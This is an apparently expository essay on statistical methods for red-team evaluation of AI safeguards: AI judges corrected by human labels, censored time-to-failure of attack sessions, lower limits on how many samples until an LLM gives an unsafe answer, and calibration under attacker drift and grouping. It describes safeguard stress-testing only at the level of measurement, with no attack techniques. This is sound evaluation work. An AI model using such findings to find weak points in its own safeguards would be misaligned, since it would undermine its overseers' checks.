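An AI judge can label thousands of outputs, but its bias remains however many it reads. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of human labels to remove that bias. They estimate the average loss as

(average automated loss on N ungraded cases) + (average human loss − average automated loss on n graded cases).

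The second part measures the judge's error. On average, the judge's bias cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is.

Suppose a system has answered 1,040 saved attack prompts. An AI judge grades all 1,040 answers, and a human reviewer grades 40 of them. Among those 40, the reviewer finds five harmful answers and the judge finds three, a difference of five percentage points. The judge marks 8% of the other 1,000 answers as harmful, and adding the five points gives a corrected estimate of 13%.

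An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. Its variance is

(variance of the automated loss)/N + (variance of the difference between the two losses)/n.

With human labels alone, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the human loss divided by n. If 10% of answers are truly harmful, 40 human labels give a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Adding a judge that disagrees with the reviewer on 5% of answers, equally often in each direction, reduces this to 3.7 points, as would having the reviewer grade 27 more answers. If the judge disagrees on 10%, the standard error rises to 5.1 points, and the team would do better without the judge. When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can therefore make the estimate less precise.

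To turn the estimate into a guarantee, Einbinder and colleagues compute an upper confidence bound on the average loss and choose a prediction rule whose bound stays below α. The guarantee holds with a chosen confidence for the particular calibration set, but it requires independent draws. On ImageNet photographs with few labels per task, the unlabelled images tended to make coverage less variable and less conservative, especially when the automated labels were reasonably accurate. In a second experiment, a language model could stop reading a text early if it lost little accuracy by doing so, and the unlabelled data let it stop earlier without exceeding the limit on lost accuracy. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) applies a similar idea to conformal prediction sets.

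The ungraded cases must come from the same source as the graded ones. A thousand automated attacks can't replace a thousand ungraded human sessions, because the attacks differ. A team could use ungraded transcripts of human sessions, but this saves only the grading time, not the six hours of attacking.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method in which experts label the cases a model is least certain about and the model labels the rest. The method guarantees accurate labels for the dataset even if the measure of uncertainty is poor, though a poor measure saves less work. A red team can use it to build a large labelled archive. But the cases the experts labelled are harder than typical ones, and according to *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026), simply adding such labels to a calibration set doesn't preserve the ordinary split conformal guarantee, so the team needs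 a separate, randomly chosen set for calibration.

### Ordered searches and indivisible sessions

Partial verification fits red-teaming best when automated tools make many attacks on each scenario and people only judge the results. A classifier ranks the transcripts by how harmful they look, and a reviewer reads down the list until they find one that is actually harmful. The threshold is the number of transcripts that reviewers need to read in a new scenario to have a 90% chance of finding a harmful one.

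This method works only if nearly every scenario has a harmful transcript. With 40 scenarios and a 90% target, the threshold is infinite if four or more have none. A safeguard fit for release should resist attack in far more than four, so the method is more useful for weak early versions. It could also suit a list of proposed fixes for each successful attack, where a person tries the fixes in order until one works. If each trial took a six-hour session, rank-layer calibration would reduce the work in the five-list example from 102 hours to 54.

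Moving between lists can reduce the saving. The reviewer in that example opens a list nine times when working rank by rank, but only five times when finishing each list in turn. If judging a candidate takes one minute, complete verification is faster when getting back into a scenario takes more than two minutes. Yu and colleagues also treat every verdict as correct, so a reviewer who becomes less careful when switching between scenarios could change the threshold.

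No such list exists for the severity rating of a live session. Before the session, the rating could be anything from 0 to 100, and no quicker check narrows that range. To find the 37th smallest of 40 severities, the team must run at least 37 sessions, and it can skip the last three only if the four highest ratings so far are equal. If the score is instead the time to the first break-in, three hours without one gives a lower bound, although attackers who run out of time need separate treatment.

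A team that only needs to know whether the threshold is below a fixed value can still save whole sessions. Suppose it commits to 40 sessions and will release the system only if the 90% limit is 50 or less. Once four sessions have exceeded 50, the team can stop, because the 37th smallest severity must be above 50 whatever the remaining sessions show. If 20% of sessions exceed 50, the fourth arrives after about 20 sessions on average, which saves around 120 hours. A favourable answer takes at least 37 sessions. Either answer is the same as all 40 sessions would have given, so this rule needs no correction, unlike stopping as soon as the limit calculated so far looks acceptable.

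*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses certificates in a similar way to choose between models, drawing on a pool of whole labels. In one case, the best of three tests allowed a choice after 73 labels, while the minimum with hindsight was 49 or 50. On six other datasets, the best procedure for choosing the next label used about 80% of the pool's labels on average. Savings as large as those on the mathematics task are unlikely when there are no long searches to leave unfinished.

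## Sessions that run out of time: predicting how long until a failure

A team can record the time to the first failure instead of the severity of the outcome. This time indicates how much effort an attack takes, but many sessions against a strong system end before any failure occurs. A four-hour session without a failure shows only that the time to failure exceeds four hours. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Censoring is common in medicine, where a study may end while most of its patients are still alive.

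T is the time to failure, and C is the session's time limit. The team knows C but observes only the smaller of T and C, and whether a failure occurred.

### Two ways to misread an unfinished session

Suppose an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour against one system, and the average time to failure is 100 hours. The team, which doesn't know this, runs four-hour sessions, and 3.9% of them end in a failure. With a very large number of sessions, it would reach these conclusions:

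| Treatment of unfinished sessions | Average time to failure | Time that 90% of attacks outlast | Time within which 90% of attacks succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct values | 100 hours | 10.5 hours | 230 hours |
| Dropped | 2.0 hours | 0.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Counted as failures at four hours | 3.9 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |

Dropping the unfinished sessions leaves only the attacks that succeeded quickly, so the system looks 50 times weaker than it is. The effect would be as strong in the medical data that *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) uses to predict survival after a positive COVID-19 test. Of the 14,861 patients, 484 had died of the disease by the cut-off date. If the survivors were dropped, it would look as if every patient dies within months.

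Counting the time limit as the failure time is less harmful. The smaller of the failure time T and the time limit C is never larger than T, so a valid lower limit on it is also a valid lower limit on T. That limit may be far too low, as in the table, but it doesn't overstate the system's strength. *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (2024) points out that the same method fails for upper limits. In the example, a four-hour upper limit meant to hold for 90% of attacks holds for only 3.9%.

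Stopping sessions at four hours sometimes doesn't change the lower limit. With 40 sessions and α = 0.1, the limit is the fourth-earliest failure time. If at least four sessions fail within four hours, the team knows that time exactly, and it doesn't matter when the other 36 would have failed. Unfinished searches can likewise leave a threshold unchanged in partial verification. If fewer than four sessions fail, the lower limit is four hours. For the system in the example, this happens 93% of the time.

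Candès and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this approach if it must work for every distribution of failure times and time limits. The resulting lower limit can be much lower than necessary. If T and C are independent and exponentially distributed with the same mean, the best lower limit on the observed time is half the best lower limit on T. Improving on this approach requires some knowledge of how the time limits were determined.

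### Letting a random quarter run longer

A red team knows this when it sets the time limits itself. Suppose it plans 40 sessions and randomly picks ten to run for up to 16 hours, while the other 30 stop at four. The sessions take at most 30 × 4 + 10 × 16 = 280 hours, compared with 640 if all 40 could run for 16 hours.

The lottery makes the ten long sessions a random sample of all 40. Candès and colleagues show that ordinary split calibration on the long sessions alone is then valid. With ten sessions and a 90% target, the lower limit is the earliest failure among them, or 16 hours if none fails, and its coverage is at least 10/11. For the system with an average failure time of 100 hours, the designs compare as follows:

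| Sessions | Hours at most | Lower limit | Its average | Chance that it is below four hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 of four hours | 160 | Fourth-earliest failure of 40 | 3.9 hours | 7% |
| 30 of four hours and ten of 16 | 280 | Earliest failure of ten | 8.0 hours | 33% |
| 40 of 16 hours | 640 | Fourth-earliest failure of 40 | 9.9 hours | 7% |

The mixed design doubles the average lower limit, but the result depends heavily on one session. The team also has to decide beforehand which sessions to use, because it loses the 90% guarantee if it computes the limits in both the first and second rows and reports the higher one.

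In the second row, the 30 short sessions take up to 120 hours and don't affect the result at all. Weighting puts them to use. To judge a candidate lower limit of L hours, where L is between four and 16, the team estimates the share of attacks that would succeed sooner:

(failures in the first four hours + 4 × failures between hour four and hour L) / 40.

An early failure can be observed in any of the 40 sessions, so each one counts once. A later failure can be observed only in a long session, and each session has a one-in-four chance of being long, so each later failure counts four times. A session that would fail at hour nine therefore adds four to the count a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. On average it adds one, as it would if the team had run every session for 16 hours. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, and it weights each observation by one divided by its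 chance of being observed.

The weights make the estimate unbiased but also more variable. A single late failure adds 4/40, or ten percentage points, to the estimate, which is the whole permitted miss rate. Suppose 10% of attacks would succeed before hour L, all of them after hour four. The standard error is then 9.5 points, compared with 4.7 if all 40 sessions ran for 16 hours. A common formula for the effective number of sessions divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For ten sessions of weight four, this gives 40²/160 = 10.

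Early failures improve the estimate. For the system in the example, at L = 10.5 hours, the standard error is 8.1 points, equivalent to about 14 full-length sessions. If 7.5% of attacks succeeded in the first four hours and another 2.5% before hour L, the standard error would be 6.4 points, equivalent to about 22 full-length sessions.

### How many answers until the first unsafe one

With automated sampling, the same approach can use far more data. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025; presented at AISTATS 2026) counts how many times a language model answers a prompt before it first gives an unsafe answer. For each new prompt, the paper aims to give a lower limit on this number that holds 90% of the time.

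They first fit a predictor on a separate set of prompts. For a prompt x and a level τ (tau), it returns q(x, τ), the number of answers before which an unsafe one should appear with probability of about τ. If each answer has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being unsafe, for example, the correct value at τ = 0.1 is 106. The predictor may be wrong, so the calibration step looks for a level at which its lower limits fail no more than 10% of the time:

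1. Give each of the n calibration prompts a limit Cᵢ on the number of answers, using random numbers with known probabilities.
2. Generate answers to each prompt until one is unsafe or the prompt reaches its limit. An automated classifier judges the answers.
3. For each level τ, find the prompts whose limit was at least q(xᵢ, τ) and that gave an unsafe answer sooner than that. These are the observed misses.
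4. Weight each miss by 1/P(Cᵢ ≥ q(xᵢ, τ)), add up the weights and divide by n. This estimates the miss rate at level τ.
5. Choose the highest τ for which the estimate is at most α at that level and every lower one. The lower limit for a new prompt is q(x, τ).

A new prompt then needs only one prediction and no sampling. The procedure simplifies a method from Gui, Hore and colleagues' (2022) *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs*. In medical data, the researcher usually has to estimate the chance that a patient's follow-up was long enough, and errors in that estimate can invalidate the coverage guarantee. Davidov and colleagues choose the sampling limits themselves, so their weights are exact.

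### Spreading the sampling budget

Long limits use up the budget, but a small chance of a long limit leads to large weights. Davidov and colleagues first choose a level, τ_prior, that they expect the calibrated level not to exceed. For each prompt x, they set a length f(x) equal to the predictor's value at that level, capped at M. The prompt gets up to f(x) answers with probability π and none otherwise. A shorter limit would not allow them to test every level up to τ_prior, and a longer one would add nothing to the estimate.

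They then choose the probabilities that make the average weight as small as possible:

minimise the average of 1/πᵢ, subject to Σ πᵢ f(xᵢ) ≤ B,

where B is the total number of answers the budget allows. In the solution, πᵢ is proportional to 1/√f(xᵢ), up to a maximum of 1. A prompt that needs 16 times as many answers therefore has a quarter of the chance of being sampled.

Suppose half the prompts need 100 answers each, half need 1,600, and the budget averages 100 answers per prompt. Allocating the same expected number of answers to each prompt would sample all of the first group and 6.25% of the second, with an average weight of 8.5. The optimal rule samples 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. With the same budget, it reduces the average weight to 6.25 and the largest weight from 16 to 10.

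The largest weight, γ (gamma), also determines the guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ in the calibration data actually collected, coverage is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ)/n).

The prompts must be independent draws from one source, and the time limits must not depend on the answers. Successive answers to one prompt may depend on each other, so the theorem also covers an attacker who adapts.

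### Thirty million answers

Davidov and colleagues' first experiment used 100,000 artificial prompts. The chance of an unsafe answer was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for 90% of the prompts, and between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for the rest. They used 45,000 prompts for calibration, with average budgets from 10 to 1,200 answers per prompt, and repeated the sampling 20 times. Their optimised method stayed close to 90% coverage and varied less than the other budgeted methods, while the uncalibrated predictor fell short of 90%. A simple lottery that ignored the prompts' predicted lengths covered far too little at small budgets and too much at large ones. As the budget grew, the optimised limits became about as high as those from calibration with unlimited sampling.

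The second experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentence beginnings. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, generated about 30 million completions, and the classifier Detoxify labelled each as toxic or not. Here the uncalibrated predictor was too cautious. The optimised method had coverage close to 90% at every budget, and its average lower limit rose with the budget until it passed the uncalibrated predictor's. Davidov and colleagues fixed the largest weight at 2, which also capped the limits at twice the average budget, so the cap rose from 20 answers at the smallest budget to 2,400 at the largest.

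With about 19,900 calibration prompts and a largest weight of 2, the formula guarantees 85.6% coverage with 95% confidence. The experiment shows that actual coverage can be closer to the target. But "unsafe" here means a Detoxify toxicity score above 0.5, and no person checked the labels. The guarantee is also marginal, so coverage may be lower among the prompts with the highest limits.

### Upper limits for tasks that arrive one at a time

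Someone who uses an AI agent for programming may want an upper limit on how many interactions a task is likely to take. If a run stops early without success, the user can't tell whether the limit was right. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) proposes PROBE, a method for tasks that arrive in sequence. Before each task, PROBE gives an upper limit U on the number of interactions until success, then uses the result to adjust later limits.

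The user may stop a run before it reaches U. A lottery then decides, with a known probability π, whether the agent continues in a sandbox until it succeeds or reaches U. The weighted error is

ê = 1/π if the run reached U without success, and 0 otherwise.

Averaged over the lottery, this equals the true chance of a miss. An existing approach, adaptive conformal inference, would feed it into the update

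next τ = τ + η(α − ê),

where τ is now the predictor's permitted chance of exceeding the limit and η (eta) sets the size of each step. A miss lowers τ and so raises the next upper limits.

This update is jerky when π is small. Every skipped task counts as no miss, which pushes the limits down until an observed miss with a large weight pushes them up again. PROBE therefore uses a model's estimate ρ (rho) of the chance of a miss and replaces ê with

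ê + ρ(1 − r/π),

where r is 1 if the lottery allowed the run to reach U and 0 if it didn't. Suppose π = 0.25 and ρ = 0.12. A skipped task then counts as 0.12, an observed success within the limit as −0.36 and an observed miss as 3.64. If the true chance of a miss is 10%, these values average 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × (0.9 × −0.36 + 0.1 × 3.64) = 0.10. The average is correct even though the model's estimate was wrong. The variance falls only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.36, because the rare large values remain.

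The budget allows an average of B extra interactions per task. If dₛ is the number needed to take task s up to its upper limit, PROBE requires

π₁d₁ + … + πₜdₜ ≤ tB

after every task t. Allowance left over from short tasks can pay for longer ones later. Within this constraint, PROBE picks the probability that its model predicts will leave the smallest shortfall in coverage. The constraint applies to expected use, so an unlucky series of lotteries can exceed the budget.

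The coverage guarantee holds for any number of tasks T fixed in advance, without assuming that the tasks are exchangeable. With confidence 1 − δ, average coverage is at least

1 − α − (Γ − A + F)/T.

Γ (capital gamma) is computed from the observed errors and the sizes of the updates, A is the sum of the corrections involving ρ, and F allows for chance in the weighted errors:

F = √(2T ln(1/δ)/g) + ln(1/δ)/3,

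where g is the smallest lottery probability allowed. With g = 0.25 and 95% confidence, F/T alone is 80 percentage points after 40 tasks and falls to five only after about 9,600. The theorem is therefore of little use for a short series of human sessions.

### Results on software-engineering runs

Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on records of agents working on real software issues from GitHub. Each test had 1,000 tasks and an average budget of 15 interactions per task. They repeated each test ten times. The baseline was adaptive conformal inference with weighted errors. The table gives coverage, with the average upper limit in brackets.

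| Target | Uncalibrated | Adaptive baseline | PROBE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 81.7% (80) | 97.4% (258) | 89.5% (113) |
| 85% | 74.4% (68) | 95.1% (229) | 84.1% (90) |
| 80% | 69.8% (63) | 91.3% (192) | 79.6% (80) |

At the 90% target, PROBE's average limit was less than half the baseline's. With an average limit of 113 and a budget of 15, it could follow only about one task in eight to the end.

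Part of the difference arises because Lotan and colleagues penalised the baseline by counting every skipped task as a miss. Without the penalty, the baseline's average limit at the 90% target was 85 interactions, but its coverage was only 84.2%. PROBE was the only calibrated version in these tests to come within one percentage point of each target. Its average limit varied more across the ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 20 interactions, compared with two for the penalised baseline.

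The outcome in the software data is the number of entries in the agent's log, whether or not the agent solved the issue. Lotan and colleagues also removed runs with more than 300 entries and capped predictions at 300, so the baseline's average of 258 was already close to the maximum. The results show that PROBE can calibrate predictions of a run's length from partial observations, but not how long agents need to solve an issue.

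### When a person does the attacking

Both methods work like split calibration, because the predictor exists before the outcome that tests it. Davidov and colleagues fit theirs once on separate prompts, while PROBE adjusts its limits after each task. Neither method refits its predictor with cases left out, so a red team that wants to keep all 40 sessions for calibration needs a predictor that can be fitted without human sessions, such as the time that automated attacks need to break the same safeguards.

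The weighted calibration rule also needs more data than a team can collect from human sessions. With 40 sessions and a largest weight of 4, the formula from Davidov and colleagues subtracts 166 percentage points from the target. Reducing that to ten points would take about 11,100 sessions, or up to 77,600 hours in the mixed design. Their rule lacks the "+1" that accounts for the unseen session. If a team applied it to ten long sessions alone, one failure would be exactly the permitted 10%, so the lower limit would be the second-earliest failure. Ignoring the 16-hour cap, that limit covers 9/11 (81.8%) of future sessions on average, while the split rule uses the earliest failure and covers 10/11.

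Human attackers remember earlier attempts, so the team gets only one failure time per scenario and attacker. Learning between sessions breaks exchangeability, but learning within a session causes no problem because the time to failure can depend on what the attacker has already tried.

Attackers who know their time limit may also plan around it. Someone who expects 16 hours may start with a slow, thorough search, while someone who expects four hours may try the quickest attacks first. The time to failure would then depend on the time limit, and the weights would be wrong. The team can prevent this by drawing the lots in advance and keeping them sealed until hour four, so that every attacker starts with the same expectations.

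Supervisors also have to let the lottery decide which sessions to extend, even when some seem close to success and others hopeless. A session that gets extra time because it looks promising doesn't represent three others. Favoring promising sessions is reasonable if the aim is to find failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) reports that, with 50 trials of AI agents, an adaptive method achieved 86.1% of the best possible score for finding serious failures, compared with 24.9% for an equal allocation. The share of those trials that failed would still be a poor estimate of the failure rate, because the method concentrates on scenarios where failures are expected.

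Some scenarios may never lead to a failure. If more than 10% of them never do, no finite upper limit on the time to failure can have 90% coverage, however long the sessions run.

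## Sessions that are not interchangeable: drift and grouped data

Every guarantee so far treats the next session as one more draw from the pool that produced the calibration sessions. Real campaigns break this assumption in several ways:

- Attackers learn. Someone who got past the safeguards in session 12 will try the same trick in session 13, so severities tend to rise and a limit based on early sessions becomes too low.
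- One person often runs several sessions. Ten sessions by one attacker reveal less about other attackers than ten sessions by ten people.
- Supervisors choose scenarios that look promising. An upper limit calibrated on those scenarios will usually be too high for ordinary ones.
- The people who attack a released system differ from those the developer hired. Some have less skill, and others have months instead of six hours.

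### Trusting some sessions more than others

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much coverage such departures can cost and use weights to reduce the loss. The weighted threshold takes three steps:

1. Before seeing the outcomes, give each session i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for sessions that probably resemble the next one. The next session itself has weight 1.
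2. Turn the weights into shares: w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).
3. Sort the scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score. The threshold is the score at which the total reaches 1 − α. If the total never gets that far, the threshold is infinite.

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule. For gradual change, a natural choice is wᵢ = ρⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ, where ρ (rho) is slightly below 1. The latest session has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on.

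For split and full conformal prediction, coverage is at least

1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the scores before and after swapping session i with the next session. An old session therefore lowers the coverage guarantee only slightly if its weight is small or if the swap barely changes the joint distribution. For the jackknife+, the same kind of loss reduces the worst-case guarantee of 1 − 2α.

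The proof extends the ranking argument:

1. Call a session strange if its score exceeds the weighted threshold computed from all n + 1 scores. Strange sessions can hold at most a share α of the total weight.
2. Pick one of the n + 1 positions at random, with probability equal to its share. The session there is strange with probability at most α.
3. Swap the new session into that position. If the published range misses the new outcome, the session now in that position is strange. Swapping with session i changes the probability of this by at most dᵢ, and averaging over the random pick gives the sum in the formula.

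If the sessions are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights do not lower the coverage guarantee. When sessions are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of session i and the session being predicted. Suppose this distance grows by 0.25 percentage points for each session further back. With 40 equally weighted sessions, the guarantee falls from 90% to 80%. With ρ = 0.95, it falls to about 83%.

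Weights help more after a sudden change. If attackers adopted a completely new technique 20 sessions ago, the formula's upper limit on the loss is 49 points with equal weights and 25 points with ρ = 0.95. A team that knows when the change happened, as it would after a patch, can avoid the loss by giving sessions from before then zero weight.

If the team knows how it selected scenarios, it can also correct for the selection more exactly. For example, if it ran high-scoring scenarios three times as often as others, it can give each of those sessions a third of the usual weight. This older method requires the selection ratio to be known or well estimated, and a scenario's outcome must not depend on why the team chose it. Barber and colleagues designed their fixed weights for changes that nobody can describe this precisely.

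### Three procedures on the same drifting data

In their simulations, a linear relationship between four inputs and an outcome stayed constant, changed abruptly twice, or drifted steadily over 2,000 cases. Predictions started after the first 100 cases, target coverage was 90%, and each setting was repeated 200 times. The weighted versions used ρ = 0.99. The table gives average coverage, with average interval width in brackets.

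| Procedure | No change | Abrupt changes | Steady drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full, unweighted | 90.0% (3.31) | 83.5% (5.99) | 83.8% (3.73) |
| Full, weighted threshold | 90.7% (3.39) | 88.4% (6.83) | 88.8% (4.29) |
| Full, weighted threshold and fit | 90.7% (3.42) | 90.6% (4.13) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Split, unweighted | 90.2% (3.34) | 83.6% (6.04) | 83.9% (3.76) |
| Split, weighted threshold | 91.5% (3.51) | 89.3% (7.09) | 89.6% (4.43) |
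| Split, weighted threshold and fit | 91.5% (3.56) | 91.4% (4.33) | 91.4% (3.59) |
| Jackknife+, unweighted | 89.9% (3.30) | 83.4% (5.98) | 83.7% (3.72) |
| Jackknife+, weighted threshold | 90.6% (3.38) | 88.1% (6.79) | 88.7% (4.27) |
| Jackknife+, weighted threshold and fit | 90.6% (3.40) | 90.5% (4.11) | 90.5% (3.44) |

All three unweighted procedures lost six to seven points of coverage, so switching between them does not protect a team from drift. Weighting the threshold recovered most of the loss but widened the intervals. Fitting the predictor with more weight on recent cases then made the intervals much narrower, because the predictor no longer averaged over outdated relationships. A red team can do this with recorded results, without additional human hours.

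Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ normally need a fit that treats all cases symmetrically, which a fit that favours recent cases does not do. Barber and colleagues restore a guarantee by picking a case at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and swapping its position in the order with the new case's before fitting, a step that split conformal does not need.

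Coverage losses were similar on real data. On 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, full conformal prediction had coverage of 85.2% without weights and 89.0% with them. Randomly shuffling the records raised unweighted coverage to 89.9%, which suggests that drift caused the loss.

A test on the 2020 US presidential election is closer to the problem of unfamiliar attackers. The procedure learned from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted changes in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere. Unweighted coverage was 74.3%. Giving more weight to counties with similar demographics raised it to 82.0%, or 84.0% when the fit used those weights too. A red team could give more weight to sessions by attackers who resemble the expected ones, but coverage may still fall short of the target.

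### Weights raise the minimum number of sessions

A finite threshold requires the calibration sessions to hold a share of at least 1 − α, which means that

w₁ + … + wₙ ≥ 1/α − 1.

The total weight thus replaces the number of sessions in the ordinary minimum, so it must be at least nine for a 90% target. With ρ = 0.95, 40 sessions have a total weight of 16.6. This is enough for 90%, but the highest coverage they can support falls from 97.6% to 94.3%.

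| ρ | Weight of the 20th most recent session | Sessions for 90% | Human hours | Sessions for 95% | Human hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no weighting) | 1 | 9 | 54 | 19 | 114 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 10 | 60 | 22 | 132 |
| 0.97 | 0.54 | 11 | 66 | 30 | 180 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 13 | 78 | Impossible | – |
| 0.92 | 0.19 | 19 | 114 | Impossible | – |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | Impossible | – | Impossible | – |

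The impossible cases arise because the total weight can never reach ρ/(1 − ρ), however many sessions the team runs. A finite threshold therefore requires ρ to be greater than 1 − α. If attackers learn so fast that only the last ten sessions are relevant, a red team can't compensate by collecting more sessions.

### A thousand images from four categories

Grouped data also raise the question of what counts as one observation. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) studies this question for factory inspection, where software raises an alarm if a product looks abnormal. For a new product category, the factory may have only one to eight images of normal items. It can borrow images from other categories, but more images of the same categories, such as bottles or cables, don't show how much the false-alarm rate varies between categories.

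They derive the smallest number of categories that could certify a limit α on the false-alarm rate in a new category:

1. Suppose that none of the n tested categories produces a single false alarm.
2. The average rate across all possible categories could still be q, if a fraction q of categories always trigger false alarms and the rest never do. The n tested categories would then all be clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.
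3. To rule out every rate above α with 95% confidence, the team needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

This takes at least 14 categories for a 20% limit, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%, however many images each contains. The last two numbers are also the numbers of independent sessions needed for 95% confidence of 90% and 95% coverage. These are minimums for the best possible result, and a single false alarm raises them. They also apply only if the certifier uses just the categories' false-alarm rates. Fewer categories might be enough with a statistical model of how categories differ, but someone would have to justify the model.

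Thai and Nguyen then tested a procedure that divides the categories into three groups, one to build a common scale, one to propose thresholds and one to check them. This left three or four categories for checking. In all 960 combinations of settings, the procedure returned a threshold of zero, at which the alarm never sounds. The lowest upper bound on the false-alarm rate was 95%, while the loosest target was 20%. All 960 failures follow from the same shortage of categories, so they are not separate evidence. Dividing the categories differently would have left at most 13 for checking, one fewer than the minimum for a 20% limit.

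When Thai and Nguyen counted images instead, they had 72 to 191 units per check, and the procedure found a usable threshold in 37–60% of cases, depending on the datasets. Those thresholds apply to another image from the same mixture of categories, but the factory's question is about a new category.

Calibrating on the new category's own images did not solve the problem either. When four normal images are left out one at a time, the lowest possible alarm level is one in five. The team set that 20% level and added random noise to the test images. The false-alarm rate was 34.1% on one collection of products, compared with 21.2% without noise, and 13.3% on another. The noise raised the scores of normal images in the first collection but hardly changed them in the second.

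### Twelve attackers with ten sessions each

Suppose a red team hires 12 attackers and each runs ten six-hour sessions, 720 hours in all. The team wants a 90% limit on the score of a session by a new attacker from the same pool, but its 120 scores come from only 12 attackers.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives a threshold for this situation. The method gives each of the K calibration groups a share of 1/(K + 1), divides that share equally among the group's cases, and reserves the remaining 1/(K + 1) for the new group. The threshold is again the score at which the running total reaches 1 − α.

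With 12 attackers, each session has a share of 1/130 and the new attacker has 1/13. The shares add up to 90% at the 117th smallest score, so three sessions lie above the limit. The ordinary rule for 120 exchangeable sessions would set the limit at the 109th smallest score, with 11 sessions above it. For a new attacker, that lower limit guarantees coverage of only 109/130, or 83.8%.

The difference is clearest when each attacker gets the same score in all ten sessions. The 109th smallest score is then that of the second-strongest attacker, and a new attacker scores at or below it with probability 11/13, or 84.6%. The 117th is the strongest attacker's score, which gives 12/13, or 92.3%. This is the highest level that 12 attackers can support, so a 90% limit is just possible, but a 95% limit needs at least 19 attackers.

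Counting sessions instead of attackers distorts pass-or-fail results even more. If the safeguards held in all 120 sessions, treating the sessions as independent draws would give 95% confidence that the safeguards fail in less than 2.5% of new sessions. With attackers as the units, the lowest available upper bound is 22.1%.

In a simulation with ten calibration groups of two cases and an 80% target, the grouped threshold averaged 85.5% coverage. A version with no share reserved for the new group averaged only 76.6%. Drawing one case at random from each group and using the ordinary rule gave 81.8%, but results varied more between trials because this method discards data. With 50 groups of five, all three methods were within 1.5 percentage points of the target.

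The grouped threshold requires sessions to be exchangeable within each attacker, but they are not, because attackers learn from one session to the next. If the claim concerns a new attacker's first session, the team can use only the first session from each of the 12 attackers and set the limit at the highest of those scores. This discards 108 sessions but keeps coverage of 12/13. The same method works for tenth sessions if the new attacker also has nine sessions of practice.

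A claim about a known attacker is a separate problem, as Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas explain in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018). One valid method uses only that person's data. Ten sessions are enough for a 90% limit on the eleventh, if the attacker has stopped learning. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the intermediate case, in which the team has seen a few sessions by the new attacker.

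Refitting procedures also have to treat each attacker as one unit. If a team leaves out a single session, the attacker's other nine still help to fit the predictor, so the left-out error will usually be smaller than the error for a new attacker. The team must leave out all ten of an attacker's sessions together, which takes 12 refits instead of 120. Lee and colleagues extend both full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ to grouped data, which lets the team use every attacker for fitting and calibration, although it still has only 12 attackers.

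Lee and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of cases is better divided into many small groups or a few large ones. For a claim about new attackers, red-team hours are much more useful when spread across more people. Nineteen attackers with one session each take 114 hours and support a 95% limit. Twenty-nine take 174 hours and can give 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage, which the 720-hour campaign can't provide. Recruiting and training 29 people also takes time, but extra sessions by people already hired add little to this claim.

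The unit depends on the claim. If the same 120 sessions covered four types of attack and the team wanted a limit for a fifth type, each type would count as one unit, and with only four units the team could support at most 80% coverage.

### Ranges that widen after a release

Some evaluations produce outcomes often enough for the procedure to follow changes as they happen. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) forecasts hourly scores for 50 AI agents. Each score combines benchmark results, adoption, online sentiment and developer activity, so it measures an agent's general standing rather than its resistance to attack.

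Their split version fits on the first 70% of each score history and calibrates on the rest. With an 80% target, its coverage was between 79% and 83% for forecasts from one hour to three days ahead. Coverage dropped after new releases because the width of the intervals stayed fixed.

The adaptive version uses adaptive conformal inference, the update rule that PROBE modifies for unfinished runs. Each miss lowers the permitted miss rate αₜ by γ(1 − α), where γ (gamma) is the step size, and so widens later intervals. Each success raises αₜ by γα. After one agent's release, the intervals widened by 35% within six hours, then narrowed again over 48 hours. In quiet periods they were 8% wider than the split intervals.

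Gao and colleagues also found that a single threshold gave poor coverage for unstable agents. Coverage averaged 64.6% for the 15 most volatile agents, and calibrating them separately raised it to 80.4% but widened their intervals by 22%. The size of the original problem is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It reports average coverage of 80.4% across all 50 agents before this correction, but it also reports about 80% for the other 35, which would put the overall average near 75%.

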